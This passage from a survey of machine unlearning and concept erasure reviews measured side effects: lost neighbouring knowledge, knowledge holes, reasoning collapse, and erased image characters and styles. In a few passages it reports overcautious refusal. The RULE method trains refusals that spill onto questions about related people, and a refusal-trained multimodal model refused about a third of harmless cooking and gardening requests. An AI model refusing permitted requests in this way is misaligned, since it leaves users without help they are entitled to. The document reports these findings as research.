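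Cong and colleagues try to avoid this with two small assistant models. They train one on the forget set and similar retained text, and the other on only the retained text. When the main model generates an answer, the method subtracts the first assistant's scores and adds the second's. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on MUSE and on a benchmark about invented authors.

MUSE doesn't measure general knowledge or reasoning. In a separate experiment, Zare Zade and colleagues removed a model's knowledge of a small group of real people and then tested it on standard benchmarks. NPO with the KL safeguard lowered the MMLU score from 63.8 to 51.8 and the score on school mathematics problems from 75.5 to 67.1. Attention smoothing with the same safeguard lowered them to 62.9 and 68.8. A method that preserves general knowledge well can therefore still weaken mathematical reasoning, although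 removing novels may have different effects from removing knowledge of people.

### Whether the works are really gone

A low score on MUSE's questions doesn't prove that a model no longer contains the works. *K-Bench* (2026) criticizes the main unlearning benchmarks and *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a popular toolkit that combines them, for checking only one kind of output. *OpenUnlearning* does, however, add more measures of memorization to MUSE, and tests of general ability after unlearning.

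MUSE also tests whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on the works. A model usually finds text from its training data less surprising than similar new text, and a statistical test can exploit the difference. If A is the test's success score, the leakage is

(A_unlearned − A_reference) / A_reference,

which Lee and colleagues express as a percentage. Zero means that the unlearned model reveals no more than the reference model. Before unlearning, Zare Zade and colleagues' model scored −57.3 on the novels, and after attention smoothing it still scored −51.0. The model had stopped copying the novels and answered questions about as poorly as the reference model, but it still treated their text as familiar. This matters most for privacy, though it also suggests that some of the memorized text may remain in the weights.

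An unlearned model may also keep writing stories that resemble the removed ones. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, in modern Dutch and English translations. They used NPO to remove about 130 of the passages. They then used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to compare each generated story with the original passage and rate features such as writing style, characters and plot from 0 to 1.

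After fine-tuning, the model reproduced the passages almost exactly. Unlearning reduced exact copying of the passages to zero. Similarity in writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1.0 to between 0.25 and 0.35, and similarity in characters, plot and world-building fell to between 0.15 and 0.35. Some stories still had characters or settings that the judge rated very similar or almost identical to the originals. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning leaves traces of a work's style and story world even after the wording is gone.

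The evidence for these traces is weaker than it first appears. Before training on the passages, the English model already averaged 0.18 for style and 0.21 for content, so the increase is small. The Dutch model started lower, at 0.08 and 0.04, which leaves a clearer difference. But the models also received different prompts. The untrained models received abstract scenarios, while the unlearned ones received the training questions, which mention characters, settings or events from the passages. A model asked for a scene with a particular character in a particular town will write something closer to the original even if it never trained on that text. Giving both models the same prompts would show how much of the similarity comes from memory.

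Unlearning also made the model worse at reproducing the works it was supposed to keep. In English, exact copying of the retained passages fell from 1.00 to 0.55, and similarity in plot from 0.98 to 0.79. In Dutch, exact copying fell from 0.95 to 0.45. Less copying might be welcome if those works were under copyright, but a developer that had paid for a licence to reproduce them would have lost some of its model's ability to do so.

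## Looking for losses that standard benchmarks miss

A model can lose a lot of knowledge during unlearning and still get the same score on MMLU. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing facts about famous people, such as the title of Stephen King's first novel, from Llama 3 8B. It also tested neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep. The first two columns below show how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, on a scale from 0 to 100.

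| Model or method | Removed facts (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| SimNPO | 44.7 | 77.0 | 62.7 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |

Under RULE, the score on neighbouring facts fell by 26.2 points, while the MMLU score did not change. Across all 15 versions of the methods in the comparison, MMLU stayed between 62.7 and 63.6, while the score on neighbouring facts ranged from 61.4 to 81.4. RULE rewards the model for refusing questions about the removed people, so some of its loss may come from overcautious refusals of questions about their colleagues. NPO doesn't teach a model to refuse, but the score on neighbouring facts still fell by 15.5 points.

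MMLU misses such losses partly because its score averages over many subjects. If 1% of the questions are close to the removed works and accuracy on those drops from 80% to 40%, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. For novels, the share of such questions is probably well below 1%, since MMLU has no literature subject.

The multiple-choice format also makes losses harder to detect, because a model that can no longer produce a name may still pick it from a list.

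### Audits of the *Harry Potter* model

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, looked for side effects in the Llama 2 model from which Eldan and Russinovich had tried to remove the *Harry Potter* novels. They confirmed that its scores on general benchmarks had barely changed. But they also questioned it by hand and compared its answers with those of the original Llama 2. When they asked it to compare different types of magical competition in fiction, it produced only blank lines.

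That question doesn't mention *Harry Potter*, and many other fantasy stories contain magical contests. A model retrained without the novels could presumably have answered it, so the unlearning procedure probably caused the failure. Much of the web's text about magical contests is probably about *Harry Potter*, and the procedure had trained the model to avoid the words it would normally use for them. The failure was only partial, however. When asked to list magical sports, the model invented some, including "Quaffling" and "Flutterball".

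The model also gave confident false answers about the books themselves. It described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* once as a mystery by Chris Moriarty about a thief and con artist, and once as a detective story by Mark P. Swift. It described Sirius Black as a former CIA agent in the "Harry Snow" series. It attributed the *Harry Potter* books to Michael Morpurgo in one answer and said in another that the series did not exist. A retrained reference model would have learned from Wikipedia who wrote the novels, so these errors are collateral loss too. Such errors are expected from a method that trains a model to replace specific names with plausible alternatives. Qu and colleagues would have preferred the model to say that it did not have the information.

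These are selected examples, and the audit gives no failure rates. Llama 2 also made things up before unlearning. The original model's list of magical sports attributed wizard's chess, which comes from *Harry Potter*, to a series by Patrick Rothfuss.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, audited the same model more systematically:

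1. They grouped similar prompts and had both the original and the unlearned model respond to them.
2. For each group, they showed a language model about 20 pairs of responses and had it describe a difference between the two models.
3. They gave this description to another language model, which scored new responses from 0 to 100 according to which model they seemed to come from. It did not know which model had written them.
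4. They accepted the description only if the scores separated the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions they had tested.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Descriptions confirmed (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 0 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 0.7 |
| Openings of sentences, many about real people | 50 | 10 |

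When completing the sentence openings, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong occupation, contradicted itself or wrote something vague. The absence of seven novels could hardly cause these errors, so the unlearning procedure probably damaged the model.

The difference was modest. Pope and colleagues measured it with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the scores correctly order two responses picked at random, one from each model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the scores always tell the models apart. The highest AUC for a confirmed description was 0.644, so even the clearest difference would lead to a wrong guess about 36 times in 100. The researchers also directly edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model. On the same sentence openings, these edits produced about 37 confirmed differences with an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.59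 for the *Harry Potter* model.

The two audits' results don't conflict. The automated audit searches for differences that recur across many prompts, so it could easily miss a rare failure such as the blank lines about magical competitions. Also, none of its three prompt sets was mainly about fiction.

### Knowledge holes

An auditor can also search for failures deliberately. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. The paper uses two methods to generate such questions.

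For "adjacent" knowledge, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from each text in the forget set. For example, a text about mixing the ingredients of a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking.

To test "latent" knowledge, the researchers trained another model to write questions that made the unlearned model fail. A language model judge scored each question from 0 to 10. A valid question scored 10 if the unlearned model answered with gibberish and less if the answer was better, while an invalid question scored 0. The question-writing model also received a bonus for variety, which discouraged it from repeating one successful question. The researchers kept only the questions that scored 10, then removed invalid questions, those answerable from the forget set, and many near-duplicates.

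The researchers tested four unlearning methods. In the table, a failure is an answer that the judge rated 1 out of 10, which usually means it was incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Failures on adjacent questions | Failures on latent questions | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, KL safeguard | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| LLMU (gradient ascent with mismatched answers) | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
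| NPO, training on retain set | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The original models failed none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the latent ones, so unlearning caused the failures. The paper's headline figures, 75.2% and 98.7%, come from different methods, and each is the worst result among the four methods.

The search collected those questions because the unlearned model had already answered them with gibberish, so the 98.7% doesn't measure how often a user would come across a hole in ordinary use. The result shows that a search can find dozens or hundreds of different holes, depending on the method, in a model whose MMLU score has barely changed.

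The adjacent questions are a better guide because the researchers wrote them without looking at where the unlearned models failed. But there were only 161 for the first three methods and 105 for RMU, and all were deliberately close to the removed text.

The removed text was also hazardous material rather than fiction. The first three methods were used to remove 50 samples about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, and RMU was used to remove biology text relevant to biological weapons. Ko and colleagues ran the first three methods until the model gave no harmful answers, a stricter aim than many copyright owners would have. Similar questions for the *Harry Potter* novels might use keywords such as "owl", "chess" and "boarding school", and the failure rate could be higher or lower.

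The choice of retain set probably contributed to the holes. The first three methods used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, as the retain set. Scores on TruthfulQA rose after unlearning (from 56.0 to 60.7 under LLMU), so a developer who tested only on that benchmark would have concluded that the model had improved.

The same experiment provides some evidence that multiple-choice tests understate damage. LLMU reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by about 4% of its original value. It reduced the score on MT-Bench, where the model writes full answers in a conversation, by 24%, from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10.

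The researchers had difficulty repairing these failures. When they trained the LLMU model on the questions they had found, it no longer failed on any adjacent questions, but some of its answers about the forget set became harmful again: 10% with ordinary training and 90% with a KL safeguard. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the original model. Over three rounds, the failure rate on adjacent questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. Each time, new searches still found latent questions with failure rates of 87% or more.

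### Ripple effects

If unlearning damages nearby knowledge most, a developer needs to know how far the damage spreads. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues measured this for hazardous biology in *RippleBench* (2025). They started with 584 topics from an existing test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For each topic, they found the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 write 352,961 different multiple-choice questions from the articles.

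They measured nearness by the similarity of the articles' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and by an article's rank in a search for the original topic. For the influenza B virus, the first ten results include other kinds of influenza. Rhinoviruses, which cause colds, appear between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond rank 500 the articles are mostly unrelated, such as lists of films.

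The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance:

R(x) = average of [accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning].

Plotting accuracy against distance from the forget set gives a curve instead of a single score for everything outside it. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight reduced accuracy most near the removed topics, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered as the topics became more distant. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance.

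The curve seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM's curve was almost the same across four model families, and RMU's was almost the same across the two on which the researchers tried it. The stopping point also matters, because accuracy kept falling as training with RMU continued, while with ELM it fell sharply early on and then partly recovered.

Surprisingly, the models also did much worse on the original test questions than on new questions about closely related topics. The developer could therefore lose some accuracy on subjects that nobody wanted to remove, while the removed subject remained partly available in different words.

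Search rank is only a rough measure of nearness. The results for Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, include an album of the same name and an article on the colour orange. Paid volunteers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one article was very close and the other distant, but only about as often as chance when both were distant. The questions are also flawed because the correct answer is B or C 82% of the time. A badly damaged model that always chose C would score 44%, which would understate the damage.

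*PreUnlearn* found a similar pattern using Wikipedia passages. The study sorted the passages into ten topic clusters and unlearned 100 different sets of 50, one set at a time. Here, nearness means belonging to the same cluster. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Passages | Increase in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
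| Forget set | 5.0 times | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.5 times | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.3 times | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Damage to text on the same topic differs clearly from damage to text on other topics in perplexity, but by only 0.7 points in accuracy. Perplexity on unrelated passages more than doubled, yet the model answered nearly as many multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Gradient ascent had no safeguard for retained text in this experiment. With the two gentler methods in the study, even perplexity on the forget set rose by a factor of at most 1.65. The damage also varied about twofold between forget sets under identical settings, so a result for one novel may not predict the result for another.

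Xu and colleagues measured how close each retained text was to the forget set by comparing the activity they produced inside the model. Losses after unlearning were largest on the texts closest to the forget set.

Unlike the attempts to fill knowledge holes, their use of this finding helped. They ranked the retained texts by distance and showed the nearest ones to the model more often during unlearning. A text's chance of selection was proportional to

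w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank/m),

where m is the number of texts that get extra weight and β sets how much they get. Suppose m is 100 and β is 2. The text at rank 50 then has a weight of 2, and every text from rank 100 onwards has a weight of 1. In two versions of their method, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 and from 65.3 to 71.1, with almost no change in how much the model forgot. Both scores were still well below the original model's 87.6.

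The three measures of nearness are quite different, so their agreement is good evidence that removing a work does the most damage to related knowledge. For a novel, that would probably be knowledge of other books in the series, then of similar books by other authors, and standard benchmarks hardly cover either.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This makes unlearning harder, because the steps may contain the removed information even if the final answer does not. Unlearning can also damage the model's reasoning in these steps, in addition to its final answers.

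In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biology knowledge from a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, then tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. After unlearning with NPO, the model got every question wrong on all three. RMU did less damage but still lowered scores significantly. Losing biology text could not plausibly make a model fail every mathematics problem, so the NPO procedure itself must have caused the collapse.

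RMU also left some of the hazardous knowledge in place. In a smaller reasoning model, 19.7% of the written reasoning still contained relevant information, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one. Wang and colleagues therefore developed R²MU, a variant that pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when the model reasons about the forget set. R²MU also trains the model on worked mathematics problems to protect its general reasoning. They report that R²MU removes more of the hazardous reasoning than RMU while preserving the model's performance on reasoning benchmarks.

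*R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) uses an existing set of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The researchers had GPT-4o write reasoning for every question, in the style of a reasoning model answering similar questions about real authors. They then fine-tuned a reasoning model with 8 billion weights on this material and tried to remove some of the authors. When they unlearned only the final answers, the facts often survived in the reasoning. Some facts also reappeared when they made the model answer without reasoning.

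*R-TOFU* tests forgetting more than reasoning ability. Yoon and colleagues check what the model has kept by scoring its final answers about the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world. A model could do well on all three and still have become worse at mathematics or following a long argument.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on these invented authors and found that the model's reasoning collapsed on 95–100% of questions about the removed ones. Asked what had inspired one author to write about health, the model produced a few disconnected words and then line breaks, and never reached an answer. These questions covered only the forget set, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that R²MU preserves reasoning on other subjects. But if a developer removed a real author this way, a user who asked about that author might get no answer, not even a refusal.

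Maccoby and Wang avoid the collapse by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their software checks the reasoning one sentence at a time. If a sentence reveals something about a removed author, the software deletes everything from that point and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. In their tests, this eliminated the collapse, and no final answer contained the removed facts. However, the method only suppresses the information, so the model still contains it.

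The losses were smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a non-mathematical reasoning benchmark. The original model in Xu and colleagues' experiment scored 40.5, and the 15 versions that had unlearned facts about famous people scored between 35.6 and 42.1. The damage to reasoning therefore seems to depend heavily on the method, the model and the test.

These four experiments removed knowledge of hazardous biology, fictional authors or famous people. They show that an unlearning procedure can damage reasoning, but they are not evidence about whether models learn to reason from novels.

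### Tests of cultural competence

Mathematics and science questions are also poor tests of whether a model still understands the culture around a removed work. A model with that understanding should be able to recognize an allusion, complete an idiom, identify a character or a passage's genre, and follow a story. Some tests cover some of these abilities, and several removal studies have used them.

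| What it tests | Test | Use in a study of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Idioms | Completing Norwegian sayings | Mímir project, with and without protected books and newspapers |
| National culture | Quiz questions from the broadcaster NRK | Mímir project, same comparison |
| Customs and daily life | CulturalBench | Apertus, but with no comparison model trained on the unfiltered text |
| Characters and invented worlds | MUSE questions from the *Harry Potter* fan wiki | Lee and colleagues, before and after unlearning the novels |
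| Following a passage from a novel | Lambada | Fan and colleagues, with and without websites that opt out |
| Understanding a whole novel | NoCha | Its 2024 results compare finished models, not models trained with and without novels |

None of these comparisons isolates how much modern fiction contributes to a model's cultural competence. Mímir's two collections differed in many ways besides their novels, and Fan and colleagues removed mostly journalism and science. The fan wiki questions come closest, but they test facts about one invented world, and a model could know every spell in *Harry Potter* and still fail to recognize a new parody of it.

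The question about magical competitions works as a small test of genre knowledge. A proper version would need many such questions about fantasy, crime, romance and other genres, including genres that the removed works don't dominate as well as ones they do. It would also need a retrained reference model to show whether a failure came from the removal procedure or from the missing novels.

A test of allusion could have the model explain what a journalist means by calling a hospital manager "Nurse Ratched", after the tyrannical nurse in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. Filtering the novel out of the training data would probably do little harm to the model's answer, because many web pages explain who the character is. Unlearning might do more harm, since a procedure that makes the model avoid the character's name could also stop it from understanding the insult. More obscure allusions would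 be a better test of filtering.

The *RippleBench* software could help build part of such a test, since it can start from any topic. Given a novel, it could find the nearest Wikipedia articles, perhaps on its sequels, its film version and similar books, and generate questions on topics increasingly distant from the novel. Those questions would cover facts about the works, so someone would still have to write sentences that allude to the works and check that human readers understand the references.

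## Characters, art styles and fan works

Developers also remove cartoon characters and artists' styles from image generators. The side effects are much like those in language models but are sometimes more visible. For example, a model can lose the ability to draw a banana after Pikachu is removed.

### How image models link words to pictures

A text-to-image model trains on pictures with captions. The training software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. A component called the text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which influence every step. After training on many captioned pictures of bananas, the model responds to the word "banana" by turning the noise into a curved yellow shape.

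Erasing a character or a style means altering the model so that naming it no longer produces it. Many methods use two copies of the model, as Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *GEM*. The "teacher" copy stays fixed, and the "student" copy learns to treat the erased name as if it were a harmless "anchor" prompt. Let u_c be the change the teacher would make to a half-finished picture when prompted with the character's name, and u_a the change it would make for the anchor. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, write the student's target as

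ū = u_a + s(u_a − u_c).

If s is 0, the student imitates the anchor. A larger s also moves it away from the character. If the anchor for Pikachu is "a cartoon animal", the difference between the two prompts includes Pikachu's yellow colour as well as its pointed ears, so a large s may teach the student to avoid yellow.

### What happens when a model forgets Pikachu

An early benchmark, *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), supplied images for testing the removal of styles and objects. Moon, Lee and colleagues looked more closely at side effects in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024). They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, and removed 33 concepts one at a time, including ten characters and ten artists' styles. They used a model that compares words and images to find the 100 dictionary words most closely related to each concept, then had the altered model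 generate ten images for each word.

| Method | Character still appears | Related words drawn correctly | Style still appears | Related words drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 57.8% | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| AC | 33.0% | 55.2% | 41.3% | 67.6% |
| SLD | 34.9% | 52.5% | 21.3% | 56.3% |
| UCE | 3.4% | 50.3% | 36.3% | 69.6% |
| MACE | 5.0% | 38.3% | 19.6% | 46.9% |
| RECELER | 2.6% | 37.1% | 3.8% | 33.7% |
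| ESD | 4.7% | 32.9% | 9.8% | 38.4% |
| SA | 16.3% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 12.7% |

UCE, which rewrites the part of the model that connects words to regions of the picture, removed characters almost completely and lowered the model's success with related words by 7.5 points. RECELER removed slightly more but lowered it by 20.7 points. No method did as well with styles. UCE did almost no damage to related words when removing styles, but the style still appeared in more than a third of the pictures. The two methods that removed styles best roughly halved the model's success with related words.

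Styles may be harder to remove because they affect texture, colour and outline all over a picture. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) compared erased artists' styles, objects and celebrities, with more than 70 of each, and found that styles depend on more parts of a model. Similar styles also have similar numerical representations. *SHIFT* (2026) therefore changes a picture only if its match with the erased style passes a threshold, so that removing Van Gogh's style does not also change pictures in other painters' styles.

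Moon and colleagues examined Pikachu in detail. The table shows how many of ten pictures contained what the prompt asked for, for each of four of the seven methods.

| Prompt | Original model | AC | UCE | ESD | RECELER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Stitch | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Minion | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Bunny | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Banana | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
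| Lemon | 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Yellow bird | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

With RECELER, the model could no longer draw Mickey or Stitch and drew only one banana in ten pictures. With MACE, it drew a banana in the wrong colour. Moon and colleagues chose these words by hand and tested each with only ten pictures, so a difference of one or two pictures means little. But the large drops are clearly damage from the procedure, because a model trained without any pictures of Pikachu would still have trained on plenty of pictures of bananas.

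### Neighbours and parent categories

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) studied everyday objects instead of characters. They wrote 5,056 prompts about 79 objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and food, and tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. When asked for things it was supposed to keep, the model drew them correctly 92% of the time before erasure but only 53–67% of the time afterwards. Accuracy fell most for the things closest to the erased object. For example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the six methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

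Erasing an object also made its properties more likely to appear on other things in the picture. With "bench" erased, the model drew a wooden bird when asked for a wooden bench and a bird. Such mix-ups occurred in 35% of pictures before erasure and 52–61% afterwards.

Erasing a parent category had little effect on its members. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", the model still succeeded with more than 91% of prompts for particular vehicles, such as "a red car", compared with 96% before. Erasing "Pokémon" might likewise leave Pikachu in place, although they did not test franchises. They got better results by erasing variations of an object one after another than by erasing them all at once. A developer who erased every character in a franchise this way would risk damaging the concepts most similar to each one.

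### Newer image and video models

Much of this research used Stable Diffusion versions from 2022. Newer image models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have a different design. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains that many older methods alter a component that FLUX does not have in the same form.

Some methods designed for the newer models do much less damage to other characters. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew four characters recognizably after researchers erased Stitch, the alien from Disney's *Lilo & Stitch*. Grebe and colleagues reported the results in the first four rows. Leghettas and Püschel ran the tests for the other three, using a different model to recognize the characters, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

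| Method | Stitch (erased) | Pikachu | Naruto | Snoopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ESD | 6% | 94% | 78% | 76% |
| EraseFlow | 0% | 61% | 17% | 13% |
| GEM | 2% | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Original model, second test | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GEM, second test | 17% | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| BEM, second test | 3% | 97% | 84% | 95% |

EraseFlow removed Stitch completely but also nearly removed Naruto and Snoopy. GEM and BEM kept most of the other characters. BEM, which learns how heavily to penalize different kinds of error during erasure, removed more of Stitch than GEM but also lost more of Naruto.

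These results are encouraging but cover only three neighbours, all famous. They don't show whether a model with Stitch erased can still draw a koala or a blue dog. An average can also hide a large loss. When Leghettas and Püschel erased Albert Einstein from FLUX with BEM, the model still drew Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama almost every time, but it drew Nelson Mandela recognizably in only 21% of pictures, compared with 81% under GEM.

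*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports a test on the video model Wan2.2-5B. Retraining the model's weights reduced the appearance rate of erased objects to 7.4%, but badly damaged picture quality. Weakening only the internal features associated with the object preserved quality much better. According to *EraseAnything++*, methods made for still images often fail on video because the erased concept can return later in the clip.

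### CommonCanvas and training without unlicensed pictures

A developer that filters its training pictures avoids this kind of damage but needs enough other pictures to replace those it removes. CommonCanvas, the image generator that Bogen and colleagues used as an example, was trained on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that people rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. CommonCanvas's training collection was less than 3% the size of LAION, the web collection used for comparison.

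General picture quality therefore seems to have suffered little, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of licensing, because the models also differed in other ways. For instance, most of the licensed pictures had no suitable captions, so the developers used another model to write them. An overall rating could also hide weakness in particular subjects, such as comic-book art.

CommonCanvas can draw other famous characters besides Mickey Mouse. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by one version of the model. It also shows a licensed training picture of Spider-Man, which suggests where the model learned to draw him. The random seeds and settings vary between pictures, so these examples show that the model can draw the characters but not how reliably. It would probably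 do much worse with a minor character whom nobody photographs as a toy or a costume.

Removing all art is a far more drastic step. *Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that 32.9% of the pictures in a collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or more than 191 million, contain artwork. For its own model, the project started with a collection of photographs and filtered out those that showed art. In samples of 10,000 pictures, this reduced the number with art from 315 to 72. The remaining ones matter because tapestries, logos and sculptures appear in ordinary photographs, just as Mickey Mouse appears in holiday photographs.

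### Models that handle both text and images

Some models take pictures as well as text and answer in words. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) tested removing characters and logos from two such models. To avoid legal problems, they invented 20 characters and logos and generated pictures of them in different settings, including as action figures and on T-shirts. They fine-tuned the models on questions about these pictures and then tried to remove 5% of the material. The table gives results for the larger model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

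| Method | Key facts forgotten | Match with correct answers about other characters and logos | General image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | About 0% | 78.2 | 73.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 82.1% | 50.5 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent, KL safeguard | 72.1% | 51.6 | 74.8 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 7.5% | 53.8 | 78.2 |
| NPO | 42.5% | 60.9 | 78.3 |
| Training the model to refuse | 11.3% | 72.0 | 79.5 |

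The methods that made models forget the most also made them much worse on the characters and logos they should have retained. No method reduced general image understanding. Gradient ascent, its version with the KL safeguard, and NPO all scored zero on the retained material when Kwon and colleagues increased the share to be removed to 20%.

After gradient ascent or the KL version, the model also forgot less when a question showed a picture of the character than when it gave the name. The model had partly lost the connection between the name and the facts, but could still recall the facts from the picture.

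*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmless requests that unlearned models can no longer handle. The models had been trained to forget 6,128 unsafe questions and answers about pictures, not copyrighted works. The researchers took ordinary patterns from the unsafe answers, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", and reused them in requests about subjects like cooking and gardening. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to these requests from 1 to 10.

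LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 7.2 before unlearning and 1.5 after unlearning with RMU. Its scores on two of three standard image benchmarks still stayed the same or rose slightly, but its score on the third fell from 39.6 to 31.7. A method that taught the model to refuse unsafe questions lowered the average to 4.0, and the model then refused about a third of the harmless requests.

You and colleagues tried to prevent this by shielding common sentence patterns from the unlearning. On LLaVA, answer quality stayed at 7.1 and the model gave no unsafe answers in their test. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same method raised the rate of unsafe answers from 17% to 80%. They think the method wrongly classified the model's habit of refusing as a common pattern and protected the wrong thing. Removing a novel could similarly weaken a model's command of ordinary storytelling features, such as the way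 a scene opens, but no one has run this test on fiction.

### Fan works as targets and as substitutes

Fan fiction, fan art and fan wikis complicate removal because they may themselves need to be removed, yet they can also provide text or pictures that substitute for other works. A franchise's owner may object to a fan story because it uses the franchise's characters, and the fan who wrote it may object because a developer copied it without asking.

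Fans and copyright owners may disagree about who controls a story. Coppa (2026) recalls in *An Archive Of Our Own \o/!* how fans founded the nonprofit behind the Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large fan fiction site. People who considered fan fiction an infringement had argued that it was "derivative" and so under the original owner's control. The founders chose the name Organization for Transformative Works to signal that they considered fan works legitimate and legal.

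Fan works contain so much about a franchise that making a model ignorant of *Harry Potter* would mean removing them as well as the books. Even a fan drawing shows what Hermione Granger looks like. The MUSE benchmark, however, treats the *Harry Potter* fan wiki as knowledge that the model should keep.

Fan fiction is an unreliable source of facts about the original novels because its writers change the plot on purpose. They may keep alive a character who died in the novel, or have two enemies marry. A model trained on the fan stories but not the novels might learn the characters' names but often be wrong about what happens to them.

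Removing fan works could also affect a model's knowledge of other fiction. *FicSim* (2025) points out that contemporary genre fiction has adopted many plot devices that fans invented or popularized. A model would therefore still learn some of the same things from published novels if fan fiction were removed, and from fan fiction if the novels were removed.

Finding every copy of a fan work is as hard as finding every copy of a news article. Cole reported in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (November 2026) that the site ao3.life had been copying fan fiction and selling audiobooks of it without permission. The site went down after authors sent 2,000 takedown notices in a day.

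### No experiment on fan fiction alone

No published experiment appears to have compared language models trained with and without fan fiction. For *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, a 2024 paper on detecting passages that may upset readers, researchers further trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 19 million passages of fan fiction, or roughly nine billion words. But they built all their fine-tuned classifiers on this version, so the effect of the fan fiction can't be determined from their results. Roland and So compared models trained with and without fiction, but they used self-published novels.

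This matters in practice because many people use chatbots to write this kind of story. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, with fan fiction and erotica especially popular. A small number of heavy users dominated, so the share of users who want such stories is probably much lower than the share of conversations. For people who do want them, a model that lost its knowledge of a franchise's characters would be noticeably worse.

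## Filtering and unlearning compared

When a publisher objects to novels in a model's training data, the developer can leave them out of the next model, unlearn them from the current one, or block certain outputs without changing the weights. A fair comparison of side effects would apply these methods to the same works and the same model. MUSE came close to this, but its models learned the *Harry Potter* novels through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

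### Matched models from pretraining

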